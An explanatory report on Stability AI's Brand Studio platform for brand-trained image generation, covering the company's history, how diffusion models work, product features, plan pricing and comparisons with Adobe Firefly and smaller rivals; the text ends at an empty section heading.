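# Stability AI's Brand Studio: image generation trained on a company's brand

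## Stability AI, image models and the launch of April 2026

Brand Studio is a paid web platform where marketing and advertising teams generate and edit images. Stability AI, the London company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, launched it on 8 April 2026, as Hiller reported in *Stability AI Launches Brand Studio Platform for Enterprise Creative Teams* (2026). Enterprise customers can train an image model on their own brand and have the platform plan and carry out multi-step production jobs. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Brand Studio*, the company said the product was for professional creative teams and argued that off-the-shelf AI tools do not work for them. It named one early partner, Huge, a digital marketing agency whose clients include global brands.

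Reporters treated the launch as a change of direction. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* describes the company as "once a major force in open-source AI" and now turning to commercial products. Hiller called the launch another step in a "pivot toward enterprise revenue streams". Stability AI made its name by letting people download its image models, and its newest open one, Stable Diffusion 3.5, dates from 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Major record labels, AMD back $76M round for Stability AI* (2026). But Brand Studio is a subscription service that the company runs for its customers, and some of the models in it belong to other firms.

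The April 2026 launch gave an existing commercial service a new name and new functions. Stability AI's *Refund Policies* lists the product as "Brand Studio (formerly Dream Studio)", and on the earlier product's page, *Dream Studio for Enterprise*, the company already offered to train private models on a customer's visual identity and products. Stability AI had sold custom work of this sort since August 2025, according to *The brands leading AI adoption don't just prompt for on-brand creative*, an account by Gnibus from the company's marketing side. In September 2026 Stability AI still listed subscription plans for Brand Studio, but by December its home page opened with Stable Audio, the company's sound generator, and the menu did not include Brand Studio. It is unclear whether new customers can still sign up.

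### The company up to June 2024

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, co-founded Stability AI in 2019. Few people knew the company until early August 2022, when it unveiled Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) recounts what followed, drawing on 20 interviews and hundreds of pages of documents. Within three days, more than a thousand people had joined the model's channel on the chat service Discord. Mostaque presented the company to investors as an open alternative to OpenAI, which kept its own image generator, DALL-E 2, private. In September 2022, the hedge fund Coatue and the venture capital firm Lightspeed led a $101 million investment that valued Stability AI at $1 billion. Weeks earlier, smaller investors had valued it at $100 million.

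Anyone can download Stable Diffusion for free, so Stability AI tried to make money from related products and services. Its first product was DreamStudio, image editing software built on the model, and it later tried paid consumer apps and paid access for programmers. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that the company had no clear business strategy at the time. It has nonetheless sold image tools since 2022, so describing it as an open-source company that turned commercial in 2026 is too simple.

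Stability AI was spending far more than it earned. Fortune (2023) reported that in October 2023, when the chipmaker Intel put in just under $50 million, the company's bills and wages came to about $8 million a month, and revenue covered only a small part of them. Data Center Dynamics, citing a Forbes investigation, reported an internal forecast of $99 million for computing alone in 2023, along with unpaid bills from Amazon, Google and the data centre company CoreWeave. The two figures do not quite match, since $99 million a year is more than $8 million a month even before wages. One comes from anonymous insiders and the other from a leaked document, and the unpaid bills may explain part of the difference. On either figure, Stability AI could not keep operating for long without new money.

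On 24 October 2023, Coatue wrote to the company's leadership, calling for Mostaque to step down and for the company to negotiate a sale. Mostaque held a majority of the votes and stayed. According to *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024), the company had early talks with several possible buyers that autumn, and senior staff kept leaving. Stability AI announced his resignation late on Friday 22 March 2024, and two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, took over for the interim. In the first quarter of that year, the company reportedly took in less than $5 million, lost more than $30 million and owed cloud providers nearly $100 million. The Information, a technology news site, first reported these figures, and other outlets repeated them, including The Decoder in *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*.

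On 25 June 2024, Stability AI (2024) announced the new group of investors that rescued it and appointed Prem Akkaraju, former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, as chief executive. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, became executive chairman. The company did not disclose the sum, but Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Names New CEO, Raises $80 Million in Fresh Funds* (2024) gives a figure of about $80 million, from an unnamed person familiar with the deal. Akkaraju promised both more open models for the community and products for large corporations. Parker listed four areas of growth, including custom models for enterprises and tools for content production. Brand Studio, launched almost two years later, combines these two.

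That December, Akkaraju told a conference that the company had no debt left and that business had seen "triple digit growth" (Hays, 2024, *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*). He declined to disclose revenue, so the starting point for that growth is unknown.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Brand Studio sells control over image generation, which involves chance. Suppose a sock company needs 200 images for an autumn campaign, with scenes that vary from a beach to a kitchen to a railway platform. Every image must show the same purple sock, with two white stripes and a small logo at the cuff, in warm, low light from the left. This example is similar to the one Gnibus uses to demonstrate the service, a made-up brand called Stable Socks.

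Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its ability to do so comes from training on a very large number of captioned pictures. In one common recipe, a program mixes each picture with random noise:

noisy picture = (1 − *t*) × original picture + *t* × noise

Here *t* is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the picture is intact, at 0.5 it looks like bad television reception, and at 1 only noise remains. The model receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the caption, and estimates which part is noise. The training program compares this estimate with the noise it added, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the estimates are good even for pictures outside the training set.

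Generation runs this in the other direction. When someone at the sock company types "a purple sock with two white stripes on a beach, warm evening light", the following happens:

1. A text encoder, itself a trained model, turns the prompt into a list of numbers.
2. The program fills a grid with random numbers. This is pure noise, with no sock in it.
3. The model estimates which part of the grid is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes a little of it.
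4. The program repeats the third step, often some tens of times. The early rounds settle the layout and the large areas of colour, and the later ones the knit of the wool and the grain of the sand.
5. A decoder expands the result to full size. Stable Diffusion does its work on a compressed version of the picture, because that takes much less computing.

The same method is also used to generate audio. SiliconANGLE reports that Stable Audio 3.0 gradually turns a file of random noise into sound, and that Stability AI condensed the usual long series of steps into one to save time.

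The same prompt gives a different picture each time because of the second step. Many pictures would fit the words "purple sock on a beach", and the starting noise determines which one the process produces. New noise changes the beach, the folds in the fabric and quite possibly the sock itself. Users can prevent this variation by reusing the seed, the number from which the noise is generated. The same seed with the same model, prompt and settings will normally reproduce the same picture. Stability AI's help page *Style and Branding Consistency* recommends reusing a seed so that users can distinguish the effect of a change in style from the effect of chance.

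A fixed seed helps only partly with the sock campaign, because the company wants 200 different scenes. Changing the prompt from a beach to a kitchen produces a different picture even from the same noise, and the seed contains no information about what the sock looks like.

### Where a general model drifts

On the same help page, Stability AI defines brand consistency as every image having the right colours, the right lighting and accurate products. It adds that style shifts easily when a team makes many images. Given how these models work, it is fairly clear where the sock campaign would go wrong with a general model and a written prompt.

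The product is the first thing to go wrong. The training pictures included many socks but not this one, so the model generates a plausible purple sock and fills in whatever the prompt left out. The stripes may be thin in one picture and thick in the next, or there may be three instead of two. The colour varies because "purple" covers a wide range of shades, while the brand uses exactly one. The lighting follows the scene, so a kitchen tends to be lit from a window or the ceiling, regardless of the lighting chosen for the campaign. A logo is even harder to reproduce because it consists of small, exact shapes, and a viewer notices one bent letter at once. A longer prompt narrows the range of results, but words can't specify the exact curve of a logo.

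Small error rates add up over a campaign. If, for illustration, the model got each of the four things (product, colour, light and logo) right in 95 per cent of images, and the errors were independent, all four would be right in 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, of images. About 37 of the 200 would need repair, and somebody would have to look at all 200 to find them. At 99 per cent for each, about eight would need repair.

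To make the same argument, Stability AI's page for its Brand Style service shows several versions of one scene, a person in purple socks in a desert with a foot on a basketball. The ball is pink in some versions and orange in another, and in one the person wears shoes. The company chose these pictures itself and gives neither the prompts nor the model, so they illustrate drift without showing how common it is. Gnibus goes further and writes that even improved base models cannot get every element right repeatedly. That may well be true of a given model at a given time. But Stability AI benefits commercially from the claim, and general models keep improving, so it needs testing against current ones.

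### Fine-tuning, reference images and two kinds of openness

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on a small, specific set of examples. The sock company would supply photographs of its sock, and the training would change the model's parameters, or add a small number of new ones, until the generated sock resembled the real one. The company would then have a separate model it could use for every later picture. Gnibus says most customers need several, for instance one for the overall style, one for the sock and one for the font.

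A **reference image** is a picture the user gives a model when generating an image, to guide its style or content. This does not change the model, so the user has to supply the reference again for the next picture. According to the help page, a tool in Brand Studio takes the colour palette and the positions of the light sources from an uploaded image. The sock company could start this way, with one good photograph and no training.

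A model has **open weights** if other people can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run them, often under a licence with conditions. If it had staff who knew how, the sock company could fine-tune such a model on its own computers, without sending unreleased designs to anyone. It could also keep using the model if the model's maker went out of business.

**Open source** is a stricter term for software or a model whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. If a licence allows free downloads but requires large firms to pay, the model has open weights but is not open source. Press reports often fail to distinguish the two. Parker did so in June 2024, when he spoke of "open-source, open access, and open-weight models". Whether Stability AI has moved away from open source depends partly on which of these it practised before.

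### The evidence on Brand Studio

Stability AI's announcement, help pages and price list set out what the company promises and charges for Brand Studio. Researchers have published experiments on the underlying techniques, such as fine-tuning and image editing. Other evidence includes customer reports and field studies of AI-made advertising, court rulings and contract terms that affect a brand's legal position, and a record of licences, model releases and investments from which to judge the company's direction.

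Most statements about Brand Studio itself come from Stability AI. The news reports of April 2026 largely restate the company's announcement and are not always reliable on details. For example, The Decoder described the Core plan as free, but Stability AI lists it at $50 a month with a free trial. The praise from Huge on Stability AI's product page is taken from Stability AI's launch announcement.

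## What the company says Brand Studio does

Stability AI describes Brand Studio in its launch announcement, on its product and plans pages, and in several guides and help articles. The guides are the most informative. The company wrote them for people already using the tools, and it mentions limits there that it leaves out of the announcement.

### Setting up the brand

An enterprise customer starts in Brand Central, where it creates and manages everything specific to its brand. The most elaborate thing it can make there is a Brand ID model, an image model trained on that brand. Stability AI says in its announcement that such a model can learn photography style, colour palette, design motifs, logo placement and composition, and adds individual products on its plans page. The customer can train its models itself with a tool in Brand Studio, or work with Stability AI's applied research team.

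In *BYOB (Bring Your Own Brand)*, a guide from shortly before the launch, Gnibus writes that 20 to 100 well-chosen images are often enough to train a model on a brand. They can include lifestyle pictures, product photographs and campaign guidelines, and they should be varied, accurate and representative of what the model has to learn. After training, the customer reviews successive versions of the model and decides which one produces on-brand pictures. Someone who knows the brand well therefore has to take part, even if Stability AI's researchers do the technical work.

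Gnibus also says that no single model can handle the style, the colour grading, the right packet for each flavour, the regional setting and the fine detail all at once. In the guide's example, a custom model for a made-up crisp brand called Stable Snacks gets the photography style right but leaves the product out of the picture. The company claims more in the announcement, where it promises that Brand ID models and Campaigns "ensure outputs follow brand guidelines".

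A Campaign covers the requirements of one season, market or audience. The team puts reference images in a folder, and the Campaign then appears as an option that users can select when they write a prompt. For autumn, the sock company might collect pictures with warm, low light from the left. A Campaign involves no training, so it should be much quicker to set up or change than a Brand ID model. Users can select one Campaign and one Brand ID model for the same prompt. Stability AI doesn't explain in the announcement or on the plans page how the platform combines the two, or what happens if they conflict, for instance if the reference images are cooler in colour than the model's training images.

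Stability AI also builds custom workflows for customers. A workflow is a fixed combination of models and tools for a job that comes up repeatedly. The company's example is product try-on: an online clothing shop wants to show the same garment on many different people, placed in exactly the same way each time, and the workflow repeats the same steps for every picture. For Stable Snacks, Gnibus lists five possible parts:

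- prompt enhancement, which adds detail to a short request
- the Brand ID model, which generates the basic scene
- relighting
- product insertion, which adds the packet of crisps
- upscaling, which increases the resolution and sharpens the fine detail

The Brand ID model does only one of these five jobs. The packet comes from a separate tool, which fits Gnibus's point that training alone did not put the product in the image. Stability AI says on its plans page that it can also set up a custom workflow as a Campaign, which users select the same way they select a folder of reference images.

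### Planning the work and choosing a model

Producer Mode, which Stability AI includes only in the enterprise plan, is for people who know what image they want but not which tools will produce it. The user describes the result, and Producer Mode draws up a step-by-step plan that takes into account the Brand ID models and Campaigns in Brand Central. It carries out the plan only after the user approves it, and the user can check the result at each stage and repeat individual steps.

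Repeating a single step is useful because image generation involves chance. If the railway platform looks right and only the sock is wrong, the team would want to keep the platform. But later steps build on earlier ones, and Stability AI does not explain in the announcement what happens to the rest of the plan when a user repeats an early step. The company mentions approving a plan but not editing one.

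Curated Model Routing chooses an image model for each task, both in Producer Mode and when a user works step by step. According to the announcement, people at Stability AI first evaluate models for brand consistency and style alignment, product accuracy, text rendering and "audience relevance", meaning whether an image's content and style suit the people it is for. They add the best models to Brand Studio, and the software chooses among them. The options include Stability AI's own Stable Diffusion, Google's Nano Banana, ByteDance's Seedream and the customer's Brand ID models. Users can also switch routing off and select a model themselves.

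Routing can work against the promise of a platform built around the customer's brand. A Brand ID model is a separate model, so if the software routes a task to Nano Banana, that step presumably does not use the customer's training, and only the prompt and reference images convey the brand. Nano Banana may still be the better choice, for example if the picture contains a lot of text. Stability AI does not say how the software weighs a general model's strengths against a custom model's training on the brand.

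Using outside models also means that some material leaves Stability AI's systems. Stability AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 30 September, allow the company to share what users submit with the providers of those models. Its *Privacy Center FAQs* describe an optional feature, "AI Enhance Prompt", that sends prompts through an intermediary, OpenRouter, to Mistral AI or DeepInfra for rewriting. The company does not specify which of its products have this feature.

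### Changing part of an image

Brand Studio has both ordinary editing tools and two that Stability AI presented as new at the launch, Precision Inpainting and Product Insertion.

In ordinary inpainting, the user paints a mask over part of the image and writes a prompt for what should appear there. Stability AI's *Maximizing Editing Features* suggests this for repairing hands and faces or swapping a prop. Precision Inpainting adds a guide layer, which the user can draw by hand, to specify what should go in the masked region. Stability AI's *How to change exactly what you meant to with precision editing* gives the example of masking a person's foot, sketching a diving flipper at the desired angle and typing "diving flippers". The sketch determines the shape and position, and the prompt determines the content and style. The company warns that Precision Inpainting takes longer than the standard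 tools.

In the announcement, Stability AI promises edits in which "other things don't change", but its guide qualifies this. A new object casts a new shadow and reflects light differently, so the company advises users to draw the mask large enough for the object's surroundings to adjust. Everything inside the mask can change, including things the user wanted to keep. For the sock company, a mask around the whole foot would give a convincing shadow but might also alter the trouser hem.

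The announcement says only that Product Insertion places a product in an existing scene and adapts it to the surroundings. The precision editing guide describes a similar function, "rapid asset insertion", but does not make clear whether it is the same tool. With this function, users can combine up to three reference images and ask for changes in conversational language, such as moving flippers from a person's feet to her hands. The instructions do not involve a mask, so users have less control over what else changes.

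According to the help article on ordinary tools, the software removes a background by estimating how far away each part of the picture is and keeping the subject closest to the camera. If a basketball were in front of the sock, it might keep the ball instead. When users put a subject in front of a new background, they can adjust its lighting on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower values adapt the subject more to the new scene and higher values preserve its original appearance. Stability AI recommends 0.1 to 0.4 for a realistic result. A company that insists on one exact purple might need a higher value, which would make the sock fit the scene less well.

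Other tools find an object by name and replace it, extend the picture beyond its edges (outpainting) or increase its resolution (upscaling). In *How to put together your first workflow in Brand Studio*, Stability AI says outpainting leaves "no seams". In the help article, however, the company tells users to extend a picture by only 25 to 50 per cent at a time, repair any visible seams with inpainting and fix small defects before upscaling. The help article is probably the better guide to everyday results, since the company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

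### From brief to approved image

The remaining functions are for managing a team. On the product page, Stability AI describes shared workspaces, where colleagues can find the same images and Campaigns, and controls that limit access to a project by role. Staff can log in with their company account (single sign-on) and comment on, mark up and approve images. Customers can also connect Brand Studio's tools to their own software or host the tools themselves. The company does not explain on the plans page how self-hosting would work with a model such as Nano Banana, which Google runs on its own servers.

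Suppose the sock company needs a wide website banner for its autumn campaign, with the purple sock on a railway platform. Using the functions Stability AI describes, the work might go like this:

1. A designer opens the project, selects the company's Brand ID model and its autumn Campaign, and describes the banner.
2. Producer Mode proposes a plan: generate the platform, insert the sock, extend the picture to banner format and upscale it.
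3. The designer approves the plan, and Producer Mode starts work.
4. The platform looks good, but the sock has three stripes instead of two. The designer repeats the insertion step and keeps the platform.
5. The shadow under the foot points the wrong way. The designer masks the foot and the ground around it and corrects the shadow with Precision Inpainting.
6. The brand manager opens the banner in the shared workspace, marks a crooked letter in the logo and asks for a correction. Once the designer has made it, the manager approves the banner.

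In this example, people find all three errors. Stability AI mentions no automatic check against the real product in its announcement or on its product page, and its *Terms of Service* (2025) makes customers solely responsible for verifying the accuracy of their images. Brand Studio may reduce the number of errors and make them easier to fix, but somebody still has to look at all 200 pictures.

Without Producer Mode, the designer has to do more by hand. In the workflow guide, Stability AI shows how to turn a portrait of a man into a wide banner. The user cuts the man out, extends the original picture to 21:9 and removes him from the extended version, leaving an empty background. The user then downloads both parts, combines them in Photoshop, Figma or another program, and returns to Brand Studio to upscale the result from 2K to 4K. Combining the parts is an important step that takes place outside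 Brand Studio, although the announcement calls the platform "end-to-end".

### What came from Dream Studio

Much of this existed before April 2026. Stability AI's earlier platform, Dream Studio, already had shared workspaces and role-based access, and the company also offered private models, custom workflows and special controls. It sold one version of this custom work as Brand Style, for which it trained models on a customer's brand, built workflows around them and delivered the result inside Dream Studio.

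| | Dream Studio and Brand Style | Brand Studio at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Custom models | Stability AI trains them for the customer | Brand ID models, which customers can also train themselves |
| Campaign looks | Style Presets, which Stability AI builds as custom workflows | Campaigns, which teams can make from reference images |
| Choice of model | Several models in one interface | Curated Model Routing chooses, unless the user switches it off |
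| Planning | Workflows for particular uses | Producer Mode draws up a plan for each request |
| Editing | Sliders, on-canvas tools and reference images | Precision Inpainting and Product Insertion added |
| Other media | Video and audio to order | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The main change is that customers can do more without Stability AI's staff. A Style Preset was a small development project, whereas a Campaign can be a folder of pictures. Producer Mode also puts together a sequence of steps that the company's researchers would otherwise have had to design. These changes should make the service cheaper for Stability AI to provide, though the company does not say so.

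Self-service training may predate Brand Studio's launch. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Stability AI Terms of Service* (2026) that Stability AI replaced "Dream Studio" with "Brand Studio" in three places on 10 April 2026, two days after the launch. One was the list of services at the beginning. The other two were in a section on small add-on models that users train themselves, so the terms already allowed such training in Dream Studio. ConductAtlas found no change in anyone's rights or obligations.

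ConductAtlas also recorded the opposite change, from Brand Studio to Dream Studio, on 19 March, and then the April change a second time on 19 April. The company may have published the new name too early and withdrawn it until the launch, or the tracker may have read different copies of the page. The terms kept their old effective date of 31 July 2025, which makes it look as if Brand Studio existed more than eight months before its launch. In June 2026, *Brand Style by Stability AI*, a listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace, still offered Brand Style inside Dream Studio.

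Brand Studio became less prominent later in the year. Stability AI (2026) announced new funding in August, describing its field as music, gaming and entertainment without mentioning Brand Studio. On 6 November, Stability AI's *Guides* still listed two articles on using Brand Studio. By 22 November, both were gone from the list, and the address of the getting-started guide led to the general list. The company's terms of 30 September still name Brand Studio among its services.

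### The Stable Socks demonstration

The Stable Socks demonstration is Stability AI's most detailed account of how it customises a platform for a brand. It predates Brand Studio and shows Brand Style in Dream Studio. Gnibus asks the reader to imagine running creative production for a sock brand that expects to need five times as many product images. In this scenario, general AI tools have been disappointing because everything they produce looks like stock photography.

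Stability AI first trains the custom models. Its researchers then combine them with editing tools in a workflow for the brand's autumn 2025 campaign, which has a retro 1990s look. Finally, they add the workflow to the brand's version of Dream Studio as a Style Preset called "Stable Socks Fall Launch". The team can then select the preset and ask for images of the socks on a horse, in a vintage car or in the ocean.

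Gnibus does not explain how the company chose the training images or how many it used. Gnibus also gives no count of training rounds, saying only that it often takes "many versions" of a model to get everything right. The whole process takes "a matter of weeks", after which the team can supposedly create images in minutes. A brand that needs only a few pictures would therefore spend most of its time on the preparation, and Gnibus does not say how many images would make the effort worthwhile.

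The demonstration is also easier than a real job because Stable Socks does not sell socks, so nobody can check a generated picture against the product. The same is true of Stable Snacks, which Stability AI says it created with its own technology in a couple of weeks. A real brand has a physical product, years of photographs that may not match each other, and customers who will complain if the product looks different from the advertisement. The demonstrations help explain the process, but they are little evidence of how accurately a Brand ID model reproduces a real product.

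### What Stability AI has not published

The announcement, plans page and guides discussed here do not explain how Stability AI trains a Brand ID model. Gnibus says only that the company adds the customer's data "on top of an existing model", which describes almost any kind of fine-tuning. The terms of service name low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and two variants of it as methods that may be available to Brand Studio users. LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. The self-service tool probably works this way, but the terms do not mention Brand ID models, and the applied research team may use other methods.

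Stability AI also does not say which existing model it starts from, which may matter more to a customer than the method. The company would need access to a model's parameters to add to them, so its own Stable Diffusion is an obvious candidate. If Brand ID models are based on the newest open version of Stable Diffusion, from 2024, customers are adapting an older model than some of the outside models on the same platform.

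Gnibus's guide gives a range of 20 to 100 images, but it does not distinguish between a general style, which can vary a little, and a product, which has to be exact. It also cites no tests, so it is unclear what a brand would gain by supplying 100 images instead of 20.

Most importantly, none of these documents contains a measurement of consistency. Stability AI could, for example, generate a few hundred images with a Brand ID model, have people compare them with the real product, and publish the share that passed. It could then repeat the test with a general model and a reference image to see how much the training adds. Without these figures, a customer cannot tell whether a campaign of 200 sock pictures would leave eight to repair, 37, or some other number.

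Stability AI also does not state in the announcement how often a Producer Mode plan leads to a usable image or how many steps users typically have to repeat. For Curated Model Routing, the company publishes its criteria but not the test images, the scores, the number of judges or the model that did best on each criterion. It also has a financial interest in which model is chosen, since it presumably has to pay Google or ByteDance when a task goes to one of their models. That does not mean the routing is biased, but without the test results, customers can check it only by switching it off and trying the models themselves, which uses the time and credits that routing is supposed to save.

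## What Brand Studio costs and how it compares with rival products

Brand Studio's brand-specific features come only with the enterprise plan, which has no public price. The individual plans, at $19 and $50 a month, include only a general image generator and editor. By contrast, Adobe lets individual subscribers train a model on their own images for a few dollars' worth of credits.

### The four plans

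Stability AI's *Brand Studio Subscription Plans Overview* lists the credits and seats (user accounts) for each plan. The company's plans page also lists the prices and functions.

| | Trial | Creator | Core | Enterprise | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | $19 a month | $50 a month | Negotiated | September 2026 |
| Credits | 500, once | 2,000 a month | 6,000 a month (earlier 5,000) | Negotiated | August 2026 |
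| Seats | 1 | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | August 2026 |
| Generation, editing and precision tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | September 2026 |
| Curated Model Routing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | September 2026 |
| Brand Central | No | No | No | Yes | September 2026 |
| Producer Mode | No | No | No | Yes | September 2026 |
| Single sign-on and project access controls | No | No | No | Yes | September 2026 |

Brand Studio is free only during a trial, which requires no credit card and ends after 500 credits, a twelfth of Core's monthly allowance. The Decoder described Core itself as free, probably because Stability AI wrote "Try our Core tier now for free" in its launch announcement.

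The trial includes everything in Core, so it offers more than Creator, the cheapest paid plan. Users who move from the trial to Creator lose Curated Model Routing, and Stability AI does not say whether they can still choose among the same outside models manually.

Creator is the newest plan. Stability AI offered only Core and Enterprise at launch and did not list Creator on 7 July 2026. In late July, the company's *STABLE AUDIO 3.0* home page still described Brand Studio as a platform "for enterprise teams". By 17 August, Stability AI's *Brand Studio's New Creator Plan!* was advertising the plan to freelancers and solo artists.

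Core has one seat, although Stability AI's plans page describes it as "What teams need to create". The terms of service forbid sharing a login, so five designers would need five subscriptions, at $250 a month, or an enterprise contract. The terms also prohibit transferring credits, so the designers could not share unused ones.

### What a credit costs

A credit costs 0.95 cents on Creator ($19 ÷ 2,000) and 0.83 cents on Core ($50 ÷ 6,000). According to Stability AI's *How Brand Studio Credits Work & Billing FAQs*, Core previously included 5,000 credits for the same $50, or 1 cent each. Without the increase, Core subscribers would pay more per credit than Creator subscribers. The article ends with an offer to "draft customer support macros", which suggests that a chatbot wrote it, but its figures match those in the plans overview.

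These rates apply only to people who use their whole allowance, because unused monthly credits expire. A Core subscriber who uses half pays 1.67 cents per credit used. Upgrading from Creator to Core adds 4,000 credits for $31, or 0.78 cents each, which is a good price for someone who needs most of them.

Subscribers can also buy extra credits. Under the terms Stability AI introduced on 30 September 2026, the credits normally expire after a year, and the company gives refunds only when the law requires them. It can also remove features or end a service without notice. Brand Studio had disappeared from the company's menu by December, so buying a large stock of credits seems unwise.

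Stability AI says the number of credits it charges for an operation depends on the computing needed, but its plans and billing articles don't list the charges, so customers can't work out the price of an image from the price of a credit. Freepik, another platform that offers many models, lists its charges in *AI Image Generator Credits*. In December 2025, an image there cost 1 credit with Freepik's Classic Fast model, 120 with Google's Nano Banana and 500 with Nano Banana Pro at 4K resolution. If Brand Studio's charges vary anywhere near as much, the choice of model could affect a customer's costs far more than the choice between Creator and Core.

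*Stability AI Review 2026* (2026), on a software vendor's blog, describes a $20 membership for Stability AI's developer interface, which programmers use to connect its models to their own software. The membership includes 6,000 credits, enough for 750 images from one model or 2,000 from another. Brand Studio charges $50 for the same number of credits, so we can't assume that a credit buys the same thing in both.

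A customer can still set a budget. If the sock company wanted to make all 200 of its autumn pictures with one month of Core credits, it could spend 30 credits on each, including failed attempts, edits and upscaling. One month of Creator would allow 10 per picture. The trial includes enough credits for a designer to finish a few typical pictures and check whether these budgets are realistic.

### The price of brand training

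On its plans page, Stability AI calls Brand ID models, including those customers train themselves, an "Enterprise Tier capability". With Core, the sock company could upload a photograph of its sock as a reference image, insert the product into a scene and correct the stripes with Precision Inpainting, but it could not train a model on the sock or set up an autumn Campaign in Brand Central. The free trial does not include these functions either, so the company would have to talk to Stability AI before trying the features that matter most to it.

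The closest thing to a public enterprise price is $180,000 for 12 months, from AWS's marketplace listing *Dream Studio by Stability AI*, which uses the platform's old name. That is $15,000 a month, as much as 300 Core subscriptions. However, the offer is marked "Private Offer Only", which means that buyers have to request their own quote, and the figure may be little more than a placeholder. The listing also does not specify how many credits the price covers or whether it includes training a model.

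### What Adobe offers

Firefly is Adobe's service for generating images, video and sound. Its Custom Models feature, still in public beta in November 2026, is the closest equivalent to a self-service Brand ID model. The user uploads 10 to 30 images with a consistent style or character, corrects the automatic captions and starts the training. Adobe offers the feature to Creative Cloud customers on paid individual plans and some team plans, where local law allows.

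Training a model costs 500 Adobe credits, and each image made with it costs 20. Adobe's Firefly Pro plan, which includes 4,000 credits a month, costs $19.99 according to CostBench's price comparison *Adobe Firefly Free Plan 2026* (2026). At that rate, training costs about $2.50 and an image about 10 cents. Training one model and making 200 images would take 4,500 credits, or roughly $22, if no image had to be redone. These prices are only a guide, because it is unclear whether Firefly Pro alone counts as one of the eligible Creative Cloud plans.

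Adobe describes the cheap version as a way to learn a style, a character or a visual tone, and does not mention products. Users can't retrain a finished model, so if the sock company moved the stripes on its socks, it would have to pay for a new model. Adobe also recommends separate models for different styles, colour palettes and characters, which is consistent with Gnibus's view that one model cannot learn everything about a brand.

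Adobe sells a separate enterprise version for larger organisations. Its training instructions distinguish a "Style" mode, for colours, shapes and backgrounds, from a "Subject" mode, for an object or character. The sock company would need "Subject" mode for its sock. According to Adobe's *Generate images using Firefly Custom Models*, only enterprises that have bought custom models can use them, and Adobe directs interested customers to its sales staff. A large brand would therefore need private quotes from both Stability AI and Adobe to compare them.

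Adobe also has a counterpart to Producer Mode, the Firefly AI Assistant, which it announced on 15 April, a week after Brand Studio's launch (Adobe, 2026). The user describes a result, and the assistant carries out the steps in Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere and other Adobe programs. This could be an advantage for jobs like the website banner in Stability AI's workflow guide, where part of the work takes place outside Brand Studio. The assistant asks questions during the work, and the user can step in at any point, but Adobe does not mention in its announcement a complete plan for the user to approve beforehand.

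In June, Adobe (2026) said the assistant was already in public beta and added functions for solo business owners and people who publish on social media. One creates a logo and colour palette from a description, which helps users who do not have a brand yet. Adobe was also testing Elements, which saves characters, places and objects for reuse in later images.

On 20 April, in its other announcement that month, Adobe (2026) introduced Brand Intelligence for large companies as part of GenStudio, its software for planning and producing marketing material. Brand Intelligence learns from written guidelines and from reviewers' comments, approvals and rejections. If the sock company's brand manager kept rejecting pictures with cold light, the system should in principle take that into account in later work. Reviewers can also comment on and approve images in Brand Studio, but Stability AI does not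 claim that its models learn from this feedback. Adobe named the telecoms brand Xfinity as an early partner but gave no price or measured results.

In the same announcement, Adobe said it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on 3D replicas of products. This is a different way to prevent the changing stripes. Software can show a 3D model of the sock from any angle without regenerating the pattern, so the number of stripes should stay the same. Someone has to build an accurate replica first, which may be worthwhile for a product that appears in thousands of pictures.

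### Smaller platforms

Several smaller companies also offer brand training, and some did so before Brand Studio existed. *How to Train Your AI Model* (Sohail, 2025), a guide on the website of the image platform ImagineArt, describes training a model of a person, product or style and using it for images and videos. The guide appeared in July 2025, nine months before Brand Studio launched.

Exactly.ai, another image platform, charges 50 credits to train a private style model, with the first one free, according to its *Credit rates for generations and trainings*. An image from that model costs 1 credit, the same as one from Nano Banana or Seedream 4.0, so training costs as much as 50 images, compared with 25 on Firefly. Training is a small part of the bill for a 200-picture campaign on either platform, so computing costs do not seem to be why Stability AI restricts Brand ID models to enterprise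 customers. The company may be charging for its researchers' time, or using the feature to sell larger contracts.

The company brand.ai says in *AI for brand management* that its software turns a brand's PDFs and presentations into structured rules that other AI tools can follow. This could help with requirements that are hard to learn from photographs, such as never putting the logo on a red background. Companies have to book a demonstration. The product their staff use to create images and text is also called Brand Studio, so reviews and prices found in a search may refer to either company's product.

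| Product | How it captures the brand | Who can use this | Public price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI's Brand Studio | Trained models and folders of reference images | Enterprise customers | None |
| Firefly Custom Models (beta) | A model trained on 10 to 30 images | Creative Cloud customers on paid individual and some team plans | 500 credits to train, 20 per image |
| Adobe Brand Intelligence | Reviewers' comments, approvals and rejections | Enterprise customers | None |
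| Exactly.ai | A private style model | Users, in exchange for credits | 50 credits to train (first one free), 1 per image |
| brand.ai | Rules taken from brand documents | Companies, after a demonstration | None |

The products' selections of outside models differ less than the companies' advertising suggests. Brand Studio, Firefly, Freepik and Exactly.ai all offer a version of Nano Banana, and all except Firefly list Seedream. Adobe has the longest list, with more than 30 models for images, video and sound. In August 2026, Adobe (2026) named Google, OpenAI, Runway and several other suppliers. Stability AI names only three on its plans page and tells customers to log in to see the rest.

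Using other companies' models also complicates legal protection. Stability AI's standard terms provide the service "as is" and promise customers no protection against copyright claims, though an enterprise contract could add some. Adobe calls its own Firefly models commercially safe, but *AI Studio*, a help article for users of its picture library Adobe Stock, says Adobe cannot verify what other firms trained their models on.

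### Why image quality matters more than the price of credits

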